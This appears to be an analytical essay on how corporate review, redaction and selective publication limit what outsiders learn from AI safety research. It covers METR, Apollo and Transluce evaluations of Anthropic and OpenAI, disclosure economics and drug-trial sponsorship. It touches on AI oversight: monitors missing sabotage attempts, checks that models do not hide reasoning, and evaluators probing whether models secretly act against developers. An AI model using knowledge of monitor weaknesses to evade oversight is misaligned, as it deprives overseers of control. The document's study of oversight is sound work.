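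Antitrust law can also make an honest statement about competitors look like an offer to collude. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

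An overview of safety research could easily need a sentence like the ones the subscribers objected to. Anthropic, for instance, has argued that it would fall behind less responsible rivals if it slowed down alone, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A lawyer worried about antitrust might want to cut "we would slow down if others did", even though readers can't understand the company's plan without it. So far the suit doesn't seem to have led Anthropic to cut such statements. Mowshowitz reads the S-1, filed five weeks after the suit, as still tying a slowdown to action across the whole industry. Lawyers check few documents more closely than an S-1, so if they left that position in, antitrust law alone is a poor excuse for cutting it from a research overview.

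## How much can companies cut from outside evaluators' reports?

A company sometimes shows an external evaluator the full text of a safety report, including what lawyers and other reviewers removed, along with some of the evidence behind it. The evaluator then tells the public whether the shorter version is fair. In October 2025, METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. It concluded that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Other readers could see where text was redacted but could not assess the missing text themselves.

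Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get this access, and the company then wants to check their text before it comes out. That is reasonable, since an evaluator could accidentally reveal a trade secret. But the evidence for a criticism is often confidential too. If METR learned privately about the invented monitor's 14 misses, the company could ask METR to leave out the number because it isn't public.

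METR's staff can't easily get around such a cut by talking to a journalist. In February 2026, METR said its confidentiality policy bars them from using non-public information to comment on AI companies.

### Posts that OpenAI had to approve

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its posts about both. Sato explained that METR edited the GPT-5 post to remove some checklist details, reasoning extracts and context about an interim report, but did not change the post's conclusions or tone. Sato thought the review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

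The checklist is probably the most important of the three. METR can't inspect everything at a company, so it asks the company to confirm certain facts, for example that training did not push the model to hide its reasoning. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max post, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers and said it had not verified them. On one point, the summary states only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions.

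METR used those assumptions in a forecast. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours and 40 minutes and projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026 in a bad case. It used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit, and considered even that too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The projection allowed for OpenAI having had a similarly capable model in-house for 60 days before the release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the calculation, but they have to trust METR's judgment of how reassuring the confidential information was.

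METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would check for confidential material and intellectual property but would not approve or reject conclusions about risk. Under the contract, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

METR found low risk from both models within the areas it studied, so neither case tested the informal understanding much. A stronger test would be how OpenAI's lawyers handle a draft in which METR concludes that a model is dangerous.

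### The four-company report

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which they had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and responded to their comments with minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

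However, a company could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the project. It could do so silently, for any reason, until it approved the first non-public fact about itself. There is no sign that any company besides the four in the report joined and then dropped out, but the public report could look the same if one had.

In a redaction statement, METR assured readers that companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This assurance is useful, but it covers only what METR judged important, which METR admitted was subjective. Companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark those gaps. A reader interested in how a particular company monitors its AI agents might have cared about those details more than METR did.

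METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it objected to redactions only when it thought it had a fairly strong case. METR said its work depends on good relationships with the companies. In its account of its funding, METR says it takes no money from them, but it does use a significant amount of free access to their models.

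Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is good practice, and METR stood by its conclusions. But it may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. METR left out unflattering claims that a company reviewer might otherwise have cut, much as a researcher might write a first draft so that it will pass review.

METR had better terms for the four-company report, but a month later, in June 2026, it again needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

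### The survey of 16 employees

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good example of what an evaluator can find in private evidence. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model was too good for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent).

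Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, explaining that it had followed up with the five and that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. A careful reader of the system card could therefore have learned about the five, but Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different".

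METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. It proposed stating that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50 percent. METR rated the error a "significant issue", one step below "critical", its rating for problems that would make it disagree with the risk report's key conclusion.

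METR's wording also makes clear how little the survey could prove. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed it met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people enter any number.

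Anthropic had shared the survey questions with METR privately, and METR found other problems. Staff could tell from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether the model belonged in ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. In the key table, Anthropic asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged staff to describe the model as weak. Anthropic had also selectively followed up with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured those employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

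METR also noticed that the survey asked staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" in the risk report. Readers would have thought the staff had ruled out more than they had. The omission is as small as the changes Google's lawyers made to Carlini's paper, and about as hard to detect without the original.

Nothing in METR's review suggests that lawyers or communications staff caused either mistake. The people who wrote the section may have summarized the survey carelessly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but considered the evidence in the risk report inadequate. It relied largely on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

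Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could tell readers about any redactions. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic used neither right. This is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's approval of METR's posts, because METR was telling the public that Anthropic had misreported its main evidence. But METR had been free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to exclude such vetoes.

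It is less clear whether Anthropic corrected its report. METR sent the company a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and two finished versions on April 27. The original version covers the risk report as it stood on April 27. METR dropped two objections from the updated version because it assumed that Anthropic would mention the participant who never answered and restore "modest". METR published the two versions together and recommended the original. In the accompanying summary, METR wrote only that it expected Anthropic to make the changes.

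Someone who reads only the updated version could easily be misled. In it, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but a footnote and an appendix explain that this depends on a correction Anthropic had yet to make. Companies and evaluators have good reasons to fix mistakes before publication, but if METR had published only the updated review, most readers would never have learned that the first summary was wrong.

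The process was also slow. METR began its official review on March 6, and by the time it finished, it had to note that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this with six METR employees, who work in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

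Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first results, published on November 5, show how much a company can remove even without veto power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

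METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Anthropic's reason is legitimate, since describing how AI speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But outsiders can't tell whether it justifies removing that much. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about it. Other scientists might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

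METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

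The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it was less candid than the private version because it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company felt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have had little reason to suspect this.

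In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it is small, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away its access at any time. These are serious limits. METR has disclosed the social ties itself, and an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw. Still, these limits did not stop METR from publicly contradicting Anthropic about a safety threshold less than two months later.

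### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ between agreements, and the assessors have disclosed some of them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is to place six staff at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the pilot's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts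 affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned over lunch that the monitor had missed 14 attempts. To publish that number, Apollo would have to find the test results or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to use the candid remarks that embedded evaluators are well placed to hear.

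Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI that starts in early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions, and Transluce can disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even if the worst behavior it finds is in one of them.

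The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version and can hear complaints about redactions. This is better than leaving every dispute to OpenAI's managers, because the committee will at least know what the public report omits and could press the company to fix it.

OpenAI's power to ask for a delay could be harmless or serious, depending on how long the delay lasts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that in September OpenAI had listed time to fix findings before publication among its principles for outside assessors. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific and feasible technical fix. Developers get traditional advance warning of security vulnerabilities, but most problems with a model's behavior go into a separate category.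 The distinction is sensible because many of those problems have no clean fix to wait for.

Less is known about what the other two may publish. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

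| Evaluation | Could the company block the text? | What could it remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Yes, where it used non-public information | Non-public information, including conclusions based on it | METR said conclusions and tone were unchanged |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Yes, through a general veto | Sensitive information | Whether Anthropic made redactions (it made none) |
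| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself | METR noted only the cuts it found highly relevant |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | No, but OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff | How cuts and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
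| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | No, but OpenAI can request a delay | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

A company can also limit a report by limiting what the evaluator sees. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short. Transluce warned that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

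By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The two sides may have understood "scope" differently, since OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in stages. But if Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo's right to explain redactions would then be of limited help, because it can't describe evidence it hasn't seen.

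## How far could review bias the published record?

Apollo knows what it asked to see and didn't get, but ordinary readers usually don't know which studies a company has run, so selective publication can mislead them. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 safety studies, and 10 of them reflect badly on its models. Reviewers don't change a word in any of the papers, but they clear all 10 favorable studies and only 5 of the unfavorable ones. Readers see 15 papers, 5 of them unfavorable, and conclude that about 33 percent of the company's studies find a problem, when the true share is 50 percent.

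### Correcting for missing studies

Readers who knew the company's release rates could correct for this bias. If the company releases half of its unfavorable studies and all of its favorable ones, readers who see 5 unfavorable and 10 favorable papers can work out that it ran 10 of each. The bias comes entirely from the difference between the two rates. If the company published half of its studies regardless of what they found, readers would have fewer papers to go on, but 5 of the 10 would be unfavorable, the same share as in all 20 studies.

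The correction is only as accurate as the release rate that readers assume. If they assume the company released a quarter of its unfavorable studies, the 5 papers become 20 and the unfavorable share is 67 percent. If they assume it released 80 percent, the share is 38 percent. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two rates.

Even a list of the company's studies, without results, would limit how wrong readers could be. If the list showed 20 studies, readers would know that 5 were missing. They could then work out that the unfavorable share was between 25 percent, if all 5 were favorable, and 50 percent, if all 5 were unfavorable.

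Neither method works when reviewers soften a paper's wording. Suppose the company publishes all 20 studies, but reviewers soften 5 of the unfavorable ones until they seem favorable. Readers would then count 5 unfavorable papers out of 20, or 25 percent, which is further from the truth than when the company withheld 5 papers. A complete list of studies wouldn't reveal the softening, because no study is missing.

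Even if an insider revealed that reviewers soften half of all unfavorable papers, readers could correct only the overall count. They couldn't tell which 5 of the 15 favorable-looking papers were misleading, which is what a customer asking about one particular monitor needs to know. Softening also comes in degrees, so a release rate can't sensibly account for a change like Google's from "dangers" to "risks". The best protection is an exact result, such as the monitor's 14 misses in 100 attempts.

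### What silence reveals

Sometimes a company publishes nothing about a hazard. Economists have studied what people should conclude from this kind of silence, mostly in cases where sellers withhold information from buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box and can't lie about it. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by disclosing the true number, even when it is low.

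Readers can partly protect themselves against vague wording by assuming the worst result it allows. If a company reports that its monitor caught "at least half" of the sabotage attempts, a skeptical reader should assume it caught half. But "missed some" allows almost any result, and a reader who assumed the worst from every vague sentence would learn very little from company papers.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal them but not misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything relevant. But if the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman can pick the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Readers of a short summary of many tests could reasonably make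 the same assumption.

Milgrom pointed out that the main result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." In research, outsiders often can't tell whether a company is hiding a study or never ran one.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain one answer, which is that managers can't prove to investors that they have nothing to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in several later models, in which full disclosure breaks down when outsiders don't know how much evidence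 someone holds and that person can't prove they lack evidence.

In a hypothetical case, 100 of 200 possible hazards from AI models are real, so each has a 50 percent prior probability of being real. A study gives an unfavorable result 80 percent of the time if the hazard is real and 20 percent if it isn't. The company publishes every favorable result and withholds half of the unfavorable ones.

Suppose first that readers know the company studied all 200 hazards. Studies of the 100 real hazards produce 80 unfavorable results, and the company withholds 40 of them. Studies of the 100 that aren't real produce 20 unfavorable results, and the company withholds 10. Readers therefore see no result for 50 hazards, of which 40, or 80 percent, are real.

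Now suppose the company had only a 50 percent chance of studying any given hazard. Of 100 real hazards, it would study 50 and withhold 20 unfavorable results, so it would publish nothing about 70. Of 100 hazards that aren't real, it would withhold 5 results and leave 50 unstudied, so it would publish nothing about 55. The hazard is therefore real in 70 of the 125 cases where the company publishes nothing, or 56 percent, which is only slightly above the 50 percent readers started with.

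The table adds two variations on these cases.

| Did the company run a study? | What it withholds | Silence about real hazards | Silence about hazards that aren't real | Chance that the hazard is real, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and readers know it | Half of unfavorable results | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% |
| 50% chance | Half of unfavorable results | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 56% |
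| 50% chance | All unfavorable results | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Yes, and readers know it | Half of unfavorable results and a fifth of favorable ones | 44 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 63% |

Readers would also put the hazard at 80 percent if the company published an unfavorable result. When they know about the study, the company therefore gains nothing by withholding such a result, because they will draw the same conclusion from its silence. If they don't know about the study, the company can suppress every unfavorable result and their estimate will stay at 60 percent. An outside evaluator who is free to reveal that a study exists can remove much of this advantage without disclosing the findings.

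The last row of the table is probably closer to how an AI company behaves, since it may also withhold good results, perhaps to protect a trade secret or because of an embargo. The more harmless reasons a company has for silence, the less reason readers have to suspect bad results. If it withheld half of its results regardless of whether they were good or bad, readers could infer nothing from its silence. Bertomeu and colleagues treat all such reasons as a cost of disclosure that the company knows and outsiders can only guess. In their model, more uncertainty about that cost makes disclosure less likely under many conditions. A company with broad, unexplained grounds for secrecy can therefore hide bad results, even if it invokes those grounds honestly most of the time.

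These calculations also assume that readers know the prior probability, the study's accuracy and the company's habits. They further assume that the company is equally likely to study a hazard whether or not it is real. Researchers are probably more likely to investigate a problem they already suspect, which would make the silence more worrying than the table implies.

Real people don't reason as carefully as Grossman's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to show information to another. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety papers probably make the same mistake, because they seldom get feedback about what a company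 withheld.

Companies disclose more bad news than the simplest economic models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts. Standard models predict none of these unless they include hidden, varying costs. Anthropic's reports on the flaws of its own AI models are therefore less strange than they might seem.

### Sponsors and medical trials

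Researchers have spent decades measuring how company sponsorship affects medical studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies reported that it worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

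In the invented count of 20 studies, withholding raised the favorable share from 50 to 67 percent, slightly more than the effect Cochrane measured. The similarity doesn't show that drug companies withhold half of their bad results, because sponsors may test more promising drugs or compare them with weak alternatives. The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of quality, and did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias those checks don't detect.

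The review also found that sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach favorable overall conclusions, and that their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The second finding comes from only six papers, and Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. But comparing conclusions with results is the closest this literature comes to measuring candor, and it was possible because trial reports contain both. Readers can make the same comparison in an AI paper that gives exact results.

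Favorable results are especially common in prominent trials. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. This is probably partly because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) studied sponsors' legal power over publication in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*. They examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated clinical trials from 1994–95. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. None of the published reports mentioned the ownership or approval terms. Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*, recounts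 how a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers over the study, which had looked uncontroversial, and eventually made a formal accusation of scientific misconduct against them.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger sample of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of these gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review a manuscript. The terms were often too ambiguous to tell a veto from a right to comment, so the 393 can't all be counted as vetoes. The published papers weren't a reliable guide to these restrictions either. In 25 of them, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but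 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions.

Kasenda and colleagues could also calculate the share of studies that reached the public, which nobody outside an AI company can do for that company's research. Ethics committees approve trials before they start and keep files on them, so the researchers had a list to check against. By April 2013, 388 of the 647 trials, or 60 percent, had appeared as full journal articles.

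In their data, 240 of the 393 trials in which the company could disapprove or review manuscripts led to an article (61 percent), compared with 28 of the 39 trials whose protocols placed no constraints on the researchers (72 percent). We would expect a gap in this direction if sponsors were blocking papers, but 39 trials are too few to establish that they were, and researchers rather than companies were formally in charge of most of those 39. The publication rates also don't show whether the unpublished trials had worse results.

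### What did trial registration change?

Registration gives everyone a version of the list that ethics committees have. A sponsor enters a trial in a public register, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before enrolling any patients, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. In the worked case, this moves readers from the second row of the table toward the first, where not publishing is nearly as damaging as publishing bad results. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005 as a condition of publishing a trial.

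The system has gaps. A later Danish study, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, started with 1,401 trials that ethics committees had approved in 2012 and early 2013, and could not find 794 of them in the registers. The search may have missed many that were registered, because the committees' website gave only limited details to search with. But an outsider who can't match a trial to its entry is little better off than if there were no register.

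Registration also did little to change sponsors' contracts. The same study obtained documents for 42 trials through freedom-of-information requests. Of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, 29 (91 percent) restricted the investigators' right to publish. Gøtzsche and colleagues had found restrictions in 91 percent of their trials from 1994–95 and 93 percent of those from 2004. The samples are small and not perfectly comparable, but they show no sign of a large improvement. In about a third of the 42 trials, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on a draft. Readers can use a register to spot missing papers, but not to tell whether a sponsor insisted on a gentler conclusion.

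### Where the comparison with AI fails

Applying the figure of 1.27 from medicine to AI companies would be a mistake. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most trial reports disclose who funded them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. AI safety papers are far less uniform. For example, two papers about monitors may use different models, different kinds of sabotage and different definitions of a miss.

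Unwelcome results are also harder to identify for an AI company. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, but an AI company might be embarrassed by a finding that its model can deceive people, or might welcome it as proof that the model is powerful and the company honest. Anyone repeating Cochrane's comparison would have to decide whether to call that result favorable.

In many sponsored medical trials, the investigators work for a hospital or university and have a contract with the company. Authors at AI companies often work directly for the company that owns the data and reviews their papers, so the medical figures may understate how much control an AI company has. However, outsiders can test a released AI model for far less than it costs to repeat a clinical trial, and a company can't hide a flaw for long if anyone with an account can find it. This doesn't help with models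 that the company uses only internally.

The biggest difference is still that AI companies have no list of every safety study they run. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, argued in 2025 that the testing and disclosure rules in pharmaceuticals, cars and aviation have "no equivalent in AI development". California's SB 53 has since narrowed the gap by requiring summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require such a list. Registering every experiment would be impractical, because AI researchers can run several in a day and change their plans after each one. Registering the main tests planned for a new model would be much easier, because there are fewer of them and the company usually chooses them in advance.

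### Counting what companies publish

Without such a list, outsiders can count only the research that is published. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions in proportion to how many authors each had.

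About 16 percent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities' papers, so by this count companies don't seem to neglect safety in general. But the definition is broad and includes alignment work that also makes products more useful.

The differences between topics are more interesting. The table gives some of the study's counts as papers per 1,000, because the universities published more than twice as much overall.

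| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about misinformation only a third as often as universities did. Reviewers who blocked papers on the subject would produce that gap, but so would a lack of interest. Companies don't seem to simply bury awkward subjects, because they wrote about hallucinations and other errors twice as often as universities did, and false answers are among the most embarrassing faults of their products. They may write more about errors because customers complain about false answers, which leads companies to hire people to reduce them, and some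 of those people write papers.

Staffing could also explain much of the medical gap. Many universities have medical schools, whose researchers have patients and clinical data nearby. An AI company that employs few doctors will publish few medical papers even if its reviewers approve every draft. Some companies' totals are also small enough for one team to make a visible difference. After the adjustment for shared authorship, OpenAI had 64 papers on all subjects over the whole period, and Anthropic had 62.

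Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws researchers toward studying models in isolation instead of products in use. They also argue that companies have economic reasons not to publicize findings that could hurt their products. That is plausible, but their count doesn't show whether a company discouraged a study, blocked the paper, or had researchers who preferred another subject.

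The method excludes system cards, so it understates what companies disclose. It includes research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but probably misses much of what DeepMind's staff post on forums, which makes the companies harder to compare. Its coverage ends in March 2025, just before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's stricter rules and months before OpenAI opened its alignment blog. More recent totals will depend heavily on whether they include short notes on blogs and forums.

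A count of topics also can't detect the edits that insiders have described. Strauss and colleagues found copyright papers by searching titles and abstracts for certain phrases. Google's lawyers reportedly had a finding about copyright removed from the training-data paper by Carlini and colleagues, but this method would probably count it as an ordinary privacy paper. Universities wrote almost nothing on copyright by this measure either, so nobody looking at the totals would have suspected a deletion.

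A closer equivalent of the Cochrane review would compare papers that test the same model for the same weakness, to see whether company authors report better results than outsiders do. Strauss and colleagues counted papers and citations, not results, so their data can't show this.

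## How does review limit a company's overview of its own safety work?

An outsider who can't read hundreds of safety papers may rely on a company's technical safety overview instead. Reuters was able to compare drafts of Google's papers with the published versions, but no draft of an overview seems to have leaked. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect and consists of the overviews themselves, their authors' later comments on them, and the companies' later disclosures.

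### Why an overview may face more pressure than a paper

The best-supported reason for limiting an overview is that readers treat it as the company's own position. Google DeepMind's overview has 30 named authors, but a Google spokesperson called it "our position paper" in a statement to Fortune (2025). If a research paper reported that a monitor missed 14 of 100 sabotage attempts, readers would see the result of one experiment, but in an overview they would take the same sentence as Google's judgment of its own safeguards.

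The other reasons are inferences. Regulators and investors have more reason to read an overview than a paper about one experiment, and a misleading statement about safety can get a company into legal trouble. Overviews also consist mostly of plans, which readers can take as the kind of public commitment that Rohin Shah said Google is wary of making.

Companies also change their policy positions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Sam Altman urged the Senate in 2023 to introduce federal licensing and outside audits for AI, but later told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in the field. If OpenAI had endorsed licensing in an overview in 2023, its policy staff would later have had to explain the contradiction. They would probably have preferred a phrase that fits either position,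 such as "common sense rules of the road", which OpenAI used in its 2025 overview.

Alarming statements can also be received badly. When Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence, many people took the post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A communications reviewer who found the same admission in a draft company overview would expect a worse reception than one employee's post received.

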